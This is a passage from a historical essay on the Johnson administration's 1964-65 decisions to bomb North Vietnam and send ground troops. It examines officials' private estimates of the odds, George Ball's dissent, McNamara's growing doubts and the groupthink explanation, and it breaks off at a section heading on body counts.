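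Johnson asked Bundy what Vietnam was worth to the country. Before Bundy could fully answer, Johnson remarked that if you start running from the communists, they may chase you "right into your own kitchen." Bundy agreed that half the world would see it that way if South Vietnam collapsed, and called this "exactly the dilemma." He suggested sending only volunteers. Johnson doubted that they would get more than a handful, and Bundy said that in that case he wasn't sure "we're the country to do this job." The two men were frank about their doubts, but Johnson's remark about the kitchen was as close as they came to working out the consequences of a defeat.

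Johnson was no happier after the campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal LBJ's Vietnam Anxiety as Own Term Begins* recounts that on election day, as he headed for a landslide win, he told his aide Bill Moyers, "I'm afraid of Vietnam."

The historian Robert Dallek warns, on American RadioWorks, that Johnson sometimes exaggerated how far he agreed with the people he consulted, so he may have overstated his gloom in these calls when he spoke to Russell, a skeptic. But he was just as gloomy with Bundy and McNamara, and he can hardly have been telling them what they wanted to hear, since they did more than anyone to urge him on in 1965.

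### The argument for bombing

On January 27, 1965, Bundy and McNamara asked Johnson for a private meeting. In Bundy's memorandum for the meeting, *Basic Policy in Vietnam* (1965), later published in the State Department's Foreign Relations series, the two men told Johnson that the existing policy could lead only to "disastrous defeat." They thought the United States could either use its military power to force the communists to change course or negotiate and salvage what little it could. They leaned toward force but wanted both options studied and argued before the president. Rusk disagreed. He thought escalation and withdrawal were both so bad that the government had to make the existing policy work.

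Bundy and McNamara argued for using force on the grounds that everything else was failing, without estimating its odds of success. Eleven days later, after a visit to South Vietnam and the attack on Pleiku, Bundy dismissed a negotiated withdrawal as "surrender on the installment plan" and recommended sustained bombing.

This time Bundy gave odds in the annex to his recommendation, printed in *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*. He wrote that he couldn't estimate the chance of success accurately, but that it might be "somewhere between 25% and 75%." That range was too wide to be very useful to a president, but Bundy thought this didn't matter much because the policy "will be worth it" even if it failed.

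Bundy thought that bombing would have political value because the United States would be seen to have tried, and that it would also help deter guerrilla warfare everywhere by making it more dangerous to wage. But he added that a failure in Vietnam "for any reason" would gravely weaken that deterrent, which greatly weakens his argument. He admitted that bombing had real drawbacks and expected significant losses of aircraft. He did not include an army on the ground among the drawbacks, though the first marines landed at Da Nang a month later.

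In his covering memorandum, *The Situation in Vietnam*, Bundy wrote that defeat looked inevitable within a year or so without new action, and he wanted the public told that the struggle would be long even "at its very best." But he also wrote that American policy within Vietnam was "mainly right and well directed" and that many of its critics' ideas were "flatly wrong." Ambassador Taylor's embassy wanted General Nguyen Khanh, the strongman in Saigon, removed. Bundy, who had been in the country for a few days, overruled the embassy because he considered Khanh by far the most outstanding military man in sight. Khanh's fellow generals ousted him before the end of the month. The memorandum supports Halberstam better than the odds do, because it shows that Bundy could be realistic about the war and still much too sure of his own judgment about Vietnam.

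On February 26, four days before Rolling Thunder began, Johnson discussed it with McNamara by phone (LBJ Presidential Library, *Telephone conversation # 6887*, 1965). He thought nothing would be "as bad as losing," but said, "I don't see any way of winning." On March 6 he asked Russell about sending the marines. He said a man can fight if he sees daylight down the road, but "there ain't no daylight in Vietnam." According to the library's summary of that call, both men were pessimistic about the air war, then four days old (LBJ Presidential Library, *Telephone conversation # 7026*, 1965).

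### McNaughton's "good doctor"

McNaughton's March 24 plan, which gave avoiding a humiliating defeat as 70 percent of the American aim, was a first draft for McNamara. In the full text, *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), he reported a near-consensus that efforts inside South Vietnam would probably fail to prevent a collapse. He also described a "trilemma" in which the government had rejected all three remedies. Bombing hard enough to break Hanoi's will might start a wider war and might not work anyway. Sending large numbers of troops brought back memories of Korea and the French defeat. Negotiating a way out would be humiliating.

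He wrote that sending troops had no obvious "circuit-breakers," because once they were in, the United States would find it hard to withdraw them without admitting defeat. He thought North Vietnam or China might match them with troops of their own, and he expected the South Vietnamese to leave more and more of the fighting to the Americans.

McNaughton nevertheless recommended preparing to send them. He thought that however badly the next one to three years went, the United States had to emerge as a "good doctor" who had "kept promises, been tough, taken risks, gotten bloodied," and hurt the enemy very badly. By this reasoning, the United States could lose the war and still achieve most of what he wanted, as long as it had visibly tried to win.

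McNaughton also listed ways to make a defeat less damaging. The United States could publicize how uniquely hopeless South Vietnam was, leave after the next coup or outburst of anti-Americanism, or make a show of strength somewhere else. He reserved these options for use after the best efforts had failed, because he thought negotiating an exit immediately carried an "overwhelming" risk of humiliation. Other officials shared this fear. The Pentagon's historians, in a passage that Famous Trials reproduces, found the word "humiliation" or equivalent phrases in "countless memoranda" from that spring and summer.

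### The odds in the summer of 1965

By June 1965 the bombing had plainly changed little. Johnson told Senator Mansfield on June 8 that "we think they are winning," according to the Miller Center's *Lyndon Johnson and Mike Mansfield on 8 June 1965*. Two weeks later he told McNamara that he was very depressed, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 21 June 1965*. He saw no program from the Defense or State Department that gave him hope of doing more than "praying and gasping to hold on" through the monsoon. He did not believe the communists would ever quit, and he saw no plan for military or diplomatic victory. But he also said he couldn't leave, because of the American treaty commitment and everything his government had said.

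In a conversation with a British official that month, McNamara said that nobody "at the centre of things" spoke of victory. Logevall cites this as evidence of pessimism, which it probably is, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because victory was not McNamara's stated aim. In a memorandum from that summer, excerpted in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, he gave the objective as a favorable settlement, which the United States would get by showing the communists that the odds were against their winning. He thought the chances of this were small "under present conditions," and he proposed changing those conditions by sending many more troops.

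On June 30, 1965, Johnson and McNamara agreed that a large deployment was a very heavy risk but a smaller one than walking out (*Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 30 June 1965*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition). In the same conversation, McNamara brought up the Bay of Pigs, for which he felt partly responsible. He said that the government had been wrong "because we failed," not because of what it did, and that it had gone in with too little force. This suggests that he still trusted a larger effort to produce a better result.

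Two days later McNaughton sent the Joint Chiefs' staff questions for a study of how much assurance the United States could have of winning, as the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a* records. He suggested that "assurance" should mean better than a 75 percent chance. His own estimates that month were lower. An online study of his career, *chapter vi numbed* (2011), gives the odds he set down while arguing for more than 400,000 troops:

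| Year | Success | Inconclusive | Collapse and American defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 1967 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 1968 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Under McNaughton's strict definition of success, Saigon would control the whole country, the guerrillas would be disarmed, infiltration would stop, and terrorism would fall to a level the rural police could handle. He gave this an even chance after three years of a very large war, and he expected the risk of collapse to double over the same period. At the end of 1967 the war was still inconclusive, which he had considered the most likely result for that year by a small margin.

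One war can't prove his numbers right or wrong, but they show that he neither expected to win easily nor thought the cause was certainly lost.

### Who still thought the war could be won

The most confident civilian was Walt Rostow, then head of policy planning at the State Department. In November 1964 he wrote to Rusk that people might be underestimating the influence of being the greatest power in the world, "if we behave like it." The following May he argued that there was no reason the United States could not win as clear a victory in South Vietnam as anticommunist governments had won in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. Rostow did hold the belief that Halberstam attributed to the whole group. In 1965 he had much less influence than Bundy or McNamara, though Johnson made him national security adviser the next year.

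The officers who answered McNaughton's questions in mid-July were also confident. They reported that, on reasonable assumptions, there was no reason the United States could not win if it had the will. On July 20, McNamara recommended that Johnson raise the force to about 175,000 men in 1965 and perhaps add 100,000 early in 1966. Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson* gives these figures. McNamara told the president that the plan had a good chance of bringing an acceptable outcome within a reasonable time, which was more hopeful than his remark to the British official or his closest adviser's estimates. He may have believed it, or he may have thought Johnson needed some encouragement to send so many men.

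*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, the Pentagon's own history of these months, traces the decision to send 44 battalions to a debate over objectives. Once officials agreed that the United States would neither leave nor "settle for a stalemate," a bigger force made more sense than a smaller one. Gelb and Betts argue that officials took each step mainly to avoid losing, and the calls and memoranda mostly support this, but some planners evidently meant the battalions to beat the enemy on the ground.

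Public statements were much more optimistic than any of this, and they are poor evidence of what officials believed. In the best-known example, General Westmoreland told Americans in November 1967 that the end was beginning to come into view. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *When General William Westmoreland Said the "End Begins to Come Into View" in Vietnam*, treats the speech as a cautionary example of promising too much. Some officials, including Rostow, had also become more optimistic in private by then, so the public optimism of late 1967 was partly sincere, but it came more than two years after the main decisions.

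For Halberstam's thesis to hold, senior advisers would need to have given good odds when they recommended bombing and troops. Bundy's range of 25 to 75 percent was too wide to be much of an estimate, McNaughton gave no better than even odds of success by 1968, and Johnson was more pessimistic than either. Among the most influential officials, the main exception is McNamara's memorandum of July 20. Logevall is therefore right that the decision did not rest on a general expectation of victory, but "doomed" is too strong a word for the odds Bundy and McNaughton gave. If the true chance was nearer one in ten, these men were overconfident despite their gloom. Advisers may also have written down more doubt than they felt, to protect themselves.

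### Why escalate against the odds?

A simple calculation helps to separate mistakes about the chance of victory from other mistakes. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the officials wrote anything like it. Let L be the harm from leaving now, W the harm from fighting the war, and M the further harm if the United States fights and loses. Let p be the chance of success. Fighting brings W for certain and M with probability 1 − p, so escalation looks better than leaving whenever W + (1 − p)M is less than L.

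Suppose that L is 100, M is 60 and p is 0.3. The expected loss from defeat after a fight is 0.7 × 60, or 42, which is 58 less than L. A war is therefore worth fighting if the losses from the fighting itself are below 58, even though it will probably fail. The table shows how this limit changes when one of the assumptions changes.

| Assumption | L | M | p | Escalation looks better if W is below |
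|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 0.3 | 58 |
| Bundy's high odds | 100 | 60 | 0.75 | 85 |
| Bundy's low odds | 100 | 60 | 0.25 | 55 |
| No chance of winning | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Losing after a fight is as bad as leaving | 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Leaving costs half as much | 50 | 60 | 0.3 | 8 |

Overconfidence about victory matters because moving from Bundy's low odds to his high ones raises the acceptable cost of the war by 30. But even with no chance of winning, a war that costs less than 40 still looks better than leaving. That 40 is the difference between L and M, or what the United States gains by having tried. McNaughton saw this value in being a good doctor, and it is why Bundy thought his policy worthwhile even if it failed.

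The case for fighting then depends on whether trying and failing would do much less harm than leaving. Bundy's own warning about failure suggests that it might not. According to Logevall, skeptics at the time argued that a long war of doubtful value would hurt American credibility more than leaving would. If both kinds of defeat do the same harm and the war can't be won, even a small war isn't worth fighting. Johnson came close to describing that situation on February 26, when he said that nothing was as bad as losing and that he saw no way of winning. He could still rationally prefer to lose later, especially if he hoped the situation would improve, but that would justify delay much better than bombing.

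The officials' larger mistake was probably overestimating the harm of leaving. Humphrey told Johnson that 1965 was the safest year to cut his losses, and the Asian governments that Clifford later visited were not very worried about falling next. Michael Lind would disagree, because he thinks the defeat of 1975 encouraged revolutions elsewhere. He may be right about some of them, but officials in 1965 treated the harm as close to unlimited without trying very hard to estimate it. Richard Goodwin, one of Johnson's speechwriters, remembered Johnson saying in July 1965 that Vietnam was like being in a plane with no engines and no parachute. Goodwin later thought that continuing, leaving and compromising had all been unpleasant choices, but not equally disastrous ones.

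Officials also misjudged W, partly because they left out Vietnamese deaths, which hardly appear in these documents as a reason against the war. By July, Johnson had a fair idea of how many American troops the war might require. Bundy's list covered American aircraft and American casualties, and McNaughton gave a better life for the South Vietnamese 10 percent of the weight. If officials had valued Vietnamese lives at anything like American ones, no plausible estimate of the harm from leaving would have justified a war that killed perhaps a million people or more.

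Johnson also made this calculation more than once. If the United States could lose with honor after fighting hard, as a good doctor can lose a patient, then leaving should have become less damaging after a year of war. The people in charge didn't think it had. In January 1966, with a large American army already in the country, McNaughton wrote that the objective was still to avoid humiliation, and that the reasons for going in were by now largely academic. Each new deployment looked acceptable compared with the damage they expected from leaving, which never diminished. Careful people could therefore make the same defensible choice several times and end up with a war that none of them would have accepted at the start.

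A defender of Halberstam could say that the officials were still arrogant, but about the war's stakes rather than their odds of winning. If they believed that the world's confidence in America depended on Saigon, they had a very high opinion of America's importance. This is a fair point and probably the best way to save part of his thesis. But Eisenhower, whose cabinet was not known for its brilliance, had said much the same about Laos.

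### Was it ironic?

Niebuhr defined an ironic failure as one that comes from a hidden defect in the actor's own strengths. Johnson, Bundy and McNaughton knew the odds were poor, so if the failure was only that officials lost a war they had expected to win, the word "ironic" would fit Rostow and few others.

Gelb and Betts put irony in their title, and Gelb explains in his 2016 preface what he meant by it. His first two ironies restate the book's argument that the United States "believed its path" into Vietnam and that its democracy was working much as usual. They don't by themselves meet Niebuhr's definition. But Gelb also traces the belief to the officials' generation, which had watched Japan take Manchuria and Hitler take Czechoslovakia while other governments did little. The officials had learned that letting aggressors win easily was dangerous, and they were determined not to be called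 appeasers.

That was real wisdom, learned through terrible loss, but the officials applied it to a civil war between Vietnamese, where much of it did not hold. They also went to war to protect their country's reputation as a guarantor, and the war made many of its allies doubt its judgment. This fits Niebuhr's description well, because much of the harm came from a virtue, the habit of keeping promises, which had served the United States well in Europe. The officials knew they might lose in Vietnam, but most of them did not see that fighting there could damage the reputation they were trying to protect.

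Niebuhr thought an ironic situation ends once people recognize their own part in it. They must then either give up some of their pretensions or cling to them more desperately, in which case the irony turns into plain evil. Most of the advisers seem never to have recognized their part, because they treated the importance of Vietnam as settled. Johnson is harder to excuse, because in May 1964 he rightly asked what Vietnam was worth to the country. A year later he sent an army there without having found a good answer.

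## What happened to doubt inside the government?

James Thomson was one of several people in Johnson's government who could have helped the president work out what Vietnam was worth. He worked on East Asia at the State Department and then for McGeorge Bundy at the White House, and left Washington in 1966 to teach at Harvard. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an article for The Atlantic, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of "the experts, the doubters, and the dissenters." He thought the government had shut out most of the experts, and that the doubters had stayed on but made very little difference.

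### Thomson's account from the inside

Thomson noticed that almost nobody tried to bring back the China specialists purged in the McCarthy years, even after Kennedy put Averell Harriman in charge of the State Department's Far Eastern bureau late in 1961. Vietnam specialists were also scarce, because Washington had long treated its Saigon embassy as an offshoot of the one in Paris and staffed it with French speakers, who could talk to educated city people but not to peasants. Diplomats also remembered what had happened to colleagues who wrote frankly from China. Frederick Nolting, an ambassador in Saigon, refused to sign candid cables about the strength of the Viet Cong.

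The government later found or trained some Vietnam specialists, but they rarely took part in the biggest decisions. Thomson describes secretaries and presidential assistants skimming briefing papers in the back seats of limousines and treating the papers as too sensitive for the specialists to check. As the specialists grew more pessimistic, energetic "can-do guys" took over their work.

Thomson called the treatment of doubters "the domestication of dissenters." His boss called him his "favorite dove," which Thomson admits gave him a considerable sense of dignity. Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." George Ball became the official devil's advocate, and the others occasionally asked him to speak and heard him out. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others that they had given the case for leaving a full hearing.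 Thomson concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet.

In the effectiveness trap, an official stays silent now so that people will listen to him later. Thomson described effectiveness as a mysterious mixture of training, style and connections, and wrote that the most ominous thing anyone in Washington could whisper about a man was that he was losing it. An official can lose it by objecting too often, so he gives way on one issue to keep his influence on later ones. If he resigns, he loses all of it, and an American cabinet officer who resigns has no seat in a parliament to go back to.

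An official who stays silent to preserve his influence may be making a sensible choice each time, but the same reasoning applies again at the next decision, when his colleagues are harder to persuade. Thomson thought that people who take part in a decision gain a stake in it, and that changing their minds later means rejecting a series of earlier choices. By 1968, he wrote, a group of able and dedicated men had been "regularly and repeatedly wrong" and believed that their place in history depended on being proved right.

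Officials found it easier to wait because they hoped events would prevent escalation. At a dinner in January 1965, Thomson took one of the highest officials in the administration aside and said he was worried about the plans to bomb North Vietnam. The official told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would come to power in Saigon first and politely ask the Americans to leave. The White House also assigned doubters to answer critics of the war. That September, Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

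Thomson's most serious charge concerns the choices Johnson received after the 1964 election. Johnson had asked for as wide a range as possible, but by Thomson's account his advisers gave him one real option, bombing the North, and two phony ones, which amounted to blowing up the world and running away. The documents partly support him. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the planning papers lists five options that William Bundy circulated on October 19, two of which involved negotiations without any new military pressure. If Thomson is right, officials had stopped treating these milder options as serious choices by the time Johnson had to decide.

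Thomson wrote from memory about colleagues he liked and a policy he had helped carry out. Ball's case is a good check on Thomson's account because Ball left memoranda and other people took notes of what he said.

### George Ball's dissent

Ball, who had learned how the French lost Vietnam while working for them, told Kennedy in November 1961 that sending combat troops would put 300,000 men in the paddies and jungles within five years. Kennedy told Ball he was "just crazier than Hell," but by the end of 1966 the United States had more than 300,000 troops in Vietnam.

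The historian Mark White thinks Ball's opposition came and went, although admirers remember him as a lonely prophet. *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* (White, 2007) examines Ball's actions at each important moment.

| Date | Decision | What Ball did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Taylor and Rostow propose combat troops | Warned McNamara and Kennedy against it |
| August 1963 | Cable encouraging a coup against Diem | Approved the cable and then defended it |
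| November 1963 | Johnson says he will not lose Vietnam | Said nothing |
| August 1964 | Tonkin Gulf Resolution | Helped draft it |
| February 1965 | Sustained bombing of the North | Did not object at the meetings, then wrote against it days later |
| April 1965 | Increase to 82,000 troops | Urged restraint and proposed a settlement |
| July 1965 | Increase to 175,000 troops | Argued for withdrawal |

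Ball attended 25 meetings on Vietnam with Kennedy and never again spoke as he had in November 1961. White thinks he was afraid of becoming isolated. In LBJ Presidential Library's *George Ball -- Interview II* (1971), Ball described his own experience of the effectiveness trap in similar terms. He said he had not challenged decisions already taken because it would have been futile and would have made people question "the credibility of everything I was contending to do."

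Ball became the official critic in September 1964, after he argued against sending another naval patrol into the Gulf of Tonkin. Johnson liked the idea of a critique of the hawks and asked him to provide one. By October 5 Ball had written 67 pages on whether the policy's assumptions were valid. He thought the existing effort would fail, and that American troops would suffer more casualties and make the Vietnamese more hostile. He expected that bombing the North would not steady the government in Saigon and would lead Hanoi to send its own soldiers south, and that Johnson would then have to send Americans to stop them. Ball preferred a settlement, even one that put the Viet Cong into a coalition government.

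Ball gave the paper to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy but not to Johnson, who was in the last weeks of his campaign. The three discussed it with Ball on November 7 and rejected it. Ball recalled that McNamara treated it "like a poisonous snake" and regarded it as "next to treason." Johnson went more than four months without seeing the paper, the fullest argument against his policy, mainly because Ball had not sent it to him. He saw it only in late February 1965, when Ball passed a copy to Moyers. Johnson found it fascinating and wanted to know why he hadn't read it before, but he had already approved the sustained bombing it warned against.

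After that Ball wrote more often and more bluntly. On June 18 he could still accept more troops for a trial period, but by July 1 he wanted to get out. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) warned that heavy casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process," after which the United States could not stop short of complete success without humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than success, and he believed his colleagues had greatly exaggerated the harm a compromise would do. The Pentagon's historians, in the text on Famous Trials, thought Ball differed from all the others because he would accept a certain but limited humiliation now to avoid a military defeat later. This time his argument reached the president promptly. The notes to Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965* list his paper with others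 by Rusk and William Bundy for a meeting with Johnson, nearly four weeks before Johnson announced the deployment.

On July 21 the advisers met in the Cabinet Room to consider McNamara's proposal. Johnson's aide Jack Valenti took handwritten notes, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Notes of Meeting*. Before Johnson arrived, the advisers were already discussing how to announce the decision, and McGeorge Bundy suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a "statement of total unanimity."

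Johnson asked whether anyone disagreed with McNamara. Ball said that he foresaw "a perilous voyage," but that he was committed if the decision was to go ahead. He seemed ready to leave it there, saying he had had his day in court. Johnson replied that Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing an alternative, and called everyone back that afternoon to hear one.

Ball then told them that the United States could not win. He showed Johnson a chart relating American casualties in Korea to public support, and predicted that rising losses would bring pressure to strike much harder at the North. He compared the war to giving cobalt treatment to a patient with terminal cancer. He suggested making proposals to the Saigon government that it could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He said he did not expect South Vietnam to stay out of Hanoi's control after that.

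Johnson asked whether other countries would call America a paper tiger, and whether it would lose credibility by "breaking the word of three presidents." Ball answered that it would be worse to show that "the mightiest power in the world is unable to defeat guerrillas." Nobody else in the room supported him. Bundy called Ball's course a radical switch from everything the government had said and done, and complained that Ball gave no weight to the enemy's losses. Rusk said he did not know where the communists would stop if the United States abandoned its commitment. Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, thought staying out carried a greater risk of world war, and compared staying out to the weakness of the democracies at Munich in 1938.

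Ball's one remaining hope was Clark Clifford, a close friend of the president, who stayed up late reading Ball's memoranda and found them persuasive. Clifford repeated many of the arguments to Johnson at Camp David on July 25, but Johnson announced the deployment three days later.

Johnson may have made up his mind before any of this. William Bundy recalled that Johnson saw McNamara and Rusk privately between the two sessions on July 21. But Johnson also asked some of the hardest questions that day, including what would stop Ho Chi Minh from matching 100,000 Americans with 100,000 more of his own men. He seems to have wanted a better option than McNamara's, but Ball could not offer one he would accept. Ball freely admitted that his plan would end with the communists in control of South Vietnam.

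White judges that Ball did "too little, too late." This is harsh on Ball's silences, because speaking up had not worked for others. Humphrey lost his place at Vietnam meetings because of his frank memo of February 1965. After Pleiku, Senator Mansfield objected to the air strike while Ball sat silent, and Johnson ordered it anyway. White's criticism is fairer for Ball's actions in 1963 and 1964, when he approved the coup cable and helped write the resolution that Johnson used to widen the war.

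### McNamara's change of mind

Ball's paper had horrified McNamara, but he soon came to share much of its pessimism. *McNamara at War* (2025), by the journalist Philip Taubman and his brother William, a political scientist, describes this change using letters that Jacqueline Kennedy wrote to McNamara over several decades and a secret diary that John McNaughton kept in 1966 and 1967. In Stanford Report's *Examining Robert McNamara’s double life* (2025), Philip Taubman says that McNamara vehemently urged Johnson to escalate in mid-1965 but decided within months that the war was militarily unwinnable. In April 1966, McNamara told McNaughton that he wanted to order the troops out "so bad that I can hardly stand it." The letters show that he had also told Jacqueline Kennedy he opposed the war.

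The historian Aurélie Basha i Novosejt used McNaughton's diary several years before the Taubmans did, and she dates the doubts earlier than they do. Her *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* (2019) argues that McNamara had little faith in military success even when he recommended bombing and troops, which he hoped would bring Hanoi to negotiate. She thinks his aggressive draft of June 1965 may have been meant to make his colleagues face where small increases were leading. This is hard to prove, since his staff wrote memoranda knowing that others might read or leak them.

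Her evidence for late 1965 is much firmer. After the first big battle between American and North Vietnamese troops, in the Ia Drang valley that November, McNamara recommended about 400,000 men for 1966 and 600,000 for 1967. He also told Johnson that relying on military action alone was "suicide," and that sending so many men with no guarantee of the result was "a terrible risk and a terrible cost." He put the chances of military success at one in two or one in three. In December he interrupted his vacation to visit Johnson's ranch and argue for a longer pause in the bombing. Johnson reluctantly agreed but blamed McNamara when the pause ended in January without a breakthrough.

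The president therefore knew that his defense secretary doubted the war, but Congress and the public did not. McNamara budgeted on the assumption that the fighting would end on June 30 of each fiscal year, and asked Congress for more money when it did not. *The Fog of McNamara* (Logevall, 2025), a review of the Taubmans' book, describes McNamara's visit to Harvard in November 1966, when several hundred students surrounded him. He climbed onto the hood of his car and told them that he had been tougher than they were when he was a student and was tougher now. Later that day, he told professors in private that he did not know of "a single square mile of Vietnam that has been pacified." In May 1967, while still saying in public that victory was possible, he wrote to Johnson that the picture of a superpower "killing or seriously injuring 1,000 non-combatants a week" was not a pretty one.

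McNamara later said he had stayed mostly out of loyalty. In an interview after he left office, he called the idea that duty to the nation came before duty to the president "heretical" and said it would destroy democracy. Taubman and Basha i Novosejt both point out, however, that his oath of office was to the Constitution. He also had other reasons to stay. Taubman says he believed that a northern victory would spread communism and feared that his resignation would encourage Hanoi. Basha i Novosejt thinks he also held a belief typical of the effectiveness trap, that nobody was better placed to resist further escalation, which might bring China into the war.

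McNamara did get some results from staying, including the bombing pause and a peace overture that he ran himself in 1967. But the number of American troops more than doubled in the two years after 1965. Publishers Weekly's *McNamara at War* (2025), a review of the Taubmans' book, notes their point that arguing harder against the war would probably have got him fired. If so, he could keep his influence only by limiting how hard he argued. Johnson moved him to the World Bank anyway, announcing it in November 1967. History News Network's *Rethinking ‘McNamara’s War’* says that Johnson suspected him of urging Robert Kennedy to run for president and wanted him in a job where he would stay quiet.

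Logevall argues that if more senior officials were willing to resign over their convictions, citizens could trust that those who stayed believed in what they were doing. When hardly anyone resigns on principle, the public can't tell what an official thinks from the fact that he stays.

One objection to resignation is that if all the doubters had left, Johnson would have had only believers around him. Clifford, who succeeded McNamara, soon became just as pessimistic, and he was in office in March 1968 when Johnson had to answer the generals' request for more men after Tet. Staying inside can evidently help, especially when an official is new to the job and has few decisions of his own to repudiate. But Clifford had sided with the hawks for part of the time since July 1965, when he pleaded with Johnson not to escalate. By that December he was opposing McNamara's bombing pause because he thought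 the government had "talked enough about peace." If McNamara had resigned in early 1966, he might not have changed Johnson's mind, but Congress would have learned of his doubts, which Johnson already knew about.

### Janis and groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis thought the problem was how the advisers behaved as a group. In *Groupthink*, he began with the Bay of Pigs and ruled out stupidity as the cause, since Kennedy's advisers were among the most talented in the history of American government. He defined groupthink as the way people think when the search for agreement in a close group overrides a realistic view of the alternatives. He thought the danger was greater in friendlier and more loyal groups.

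Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Group members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold stereotyped views of the enemy. They put pressure on anyone who expresses doubt, censor themselves and mistake silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards," who protect the group from unwelcome information.

Janis saw several symptoms of groupthink in Johnson's circle. Moyers said after resigning that there had been an unspoken confidence that "when the chips were really down, the other people would fold." Janis also cited Thomson's story of officials who expected six weeks of bombing to bring Hanoi to peace talks and, when asked what would happen if it didn't, answered that another four weeks would do it. In 1966 Johnson and his advisers chose bombing targets at their regular Tuesday lunches. They rated each target for its military advantage,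 the risk to American aircraft, the danger of a wider war and the likely civilian casualties, then averaged the scores. Janis suspected that this routine made them feel morally justified because civilian deaths were on the checklist, but he admitted that he had little evidence.

Janis relied on Thomson for much of this, but they described different things. In Thomson's effectiveness trap, an official knows that he disagrees and decides not to say so. Janis called groupthink "non-deliberate," because members absorb the group's loyalties and come to believe in its plans. Ball's silences were deliberate, and so were McNamara's in public. Johnson told Russell and McNamara that he saw no way to win, which is hard to reconcile with an illusion of invulnerability. Janis also thought that the group tolerated dissenters only if they left its basic assumptions alone, but Ball kept his job after writing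 67 pages attacking those assumptions.

Historians with better access to the records have mostly found more argument than Janis did. In *Uncertain Warriors*, Barrett (1993) rejects the popular picture of Johnson as a bully who refused to hear differing opinions. Barrett uses memoranda, letters, diaries and notes to reconstruct a complex system of consultation, which Johnson kept secret because he feared leaks. Barrett thinks this system produced a disastrous policy because Johnson and his advisers shared an outdated view of the world. Burke and Greenstein, in *How Presidents Test Reality*, compare Johnson in 1965 with Eisenhower in 1954, when the French were about to lose at Dien Bien Phu. Both presidents argued intensely with aides for and against intervention. Eisenhower stayed out but Johnson went in, so open disagreement was evidently not enough to prevent a war.

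Janis recommended a devil's advocate, outside advice and a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before a final decision. Johnson had some version of all three in July 1965. He heard Ball's objections, reconvened his advisers to hear Ball again, and consulted a group of elder statesmen known as the Wise Men. According to Basha i Novosejt, the Wise Men had not seen all the intelligence on Vietnam and encouraged Johnson to act decisively. One of them was John McCloy, evidently a less consistent doubter than Edward Tenner suggests. Janis could fairly reply that letting one man object fell well short of his advice, which was that every member should act as a critic and the leader should hide his own preference.

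In 1998 the Stanford psychologist Roderick Kramer reassessed groupthink using documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded that Janis had made too much of the advisers' wish to stay united and too little of politics. He argued that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and above all wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. This explanation fits Johnson's behavior better than groupthink does. It doesn't explain why Johnson ignored Humphrey, an expert politician who told him that leaving would be safer, but Kramer's argument is about how Johnson saw the risks, and Johnson may have misjudged them.

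### Heard, hidden or suppressed

The evidence from July 1965 most strongly suggests that Johnson heard the doubts but decided other concerns outweighed them. He received Ball's paper early in the month, listened to him twice on July 21 and heard Clifford four days later. He accepted much of what Ball and Clifford said about the fighting but thought losing would be worse.

More of the doubt about the February decision to bomb was private. Ball said nothing at the key meetings, and his long paper had not reached the president. From late 1965, doubts were hidden mainly from people outside the executive branch. McNamara told Johnson what he thought, and Johnson discounted it, but senators voted money for the war without knowing that McNamara, its chief manager, doubted it could be won. Officials suppressed some unwelcome views outright, but mostly those of specialists well below cabinet rank,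 such as the diplomats whose cables Nolting would not sign. The groupthink explanation fits best in the autumn of 1964, when the serious options narrowed to one, though the evidence for this comes mainly from Thomson.

The loss of specialists may still have mattered a great deal. Johnson already had plenty of pessimism about the fighting, but almost nobody in the Cabinet Room except Ball questioned how much harm a defeat would do in the rest of the world, and people who knew the rest of Asia could have helped him. Officials said, for example, that the American stand in Vietnam had helped bring about the change of power in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966. Thomson spent six months at the White House trying to prove it and had to admit that he couldn't.

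## Did measurement and analysis mislead the officials?

Johnson's government had few people who knew Vietnam well, but it collected an enormous number of figures about the war, and many people came to blame the figures. The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022) retells a joke from Harry Summers's *On Strategy*. In 1969, Nixon's new officials feed a Pentagon computer everything measurable about the United States and North Vietnam, from population to tanks, ask when they will win, and are told that they won in 1964.

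The joke assumes that officials trusted their calculations. They might instead have calculated badly or ignored good calculations. The two best-known measures of the war, the body count and the monthly ratings of hamlets, became important only in 1966 and 1967, so they can't have persuaded Johnson to send an army in 1965, though they may have helped to keep it there. Earlier figures, such as Saigon's claims about its strategic hamlets, had misled Washington. But figures also showed State Department officials in October 1963 that the war was going badly.

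### Counting the dead

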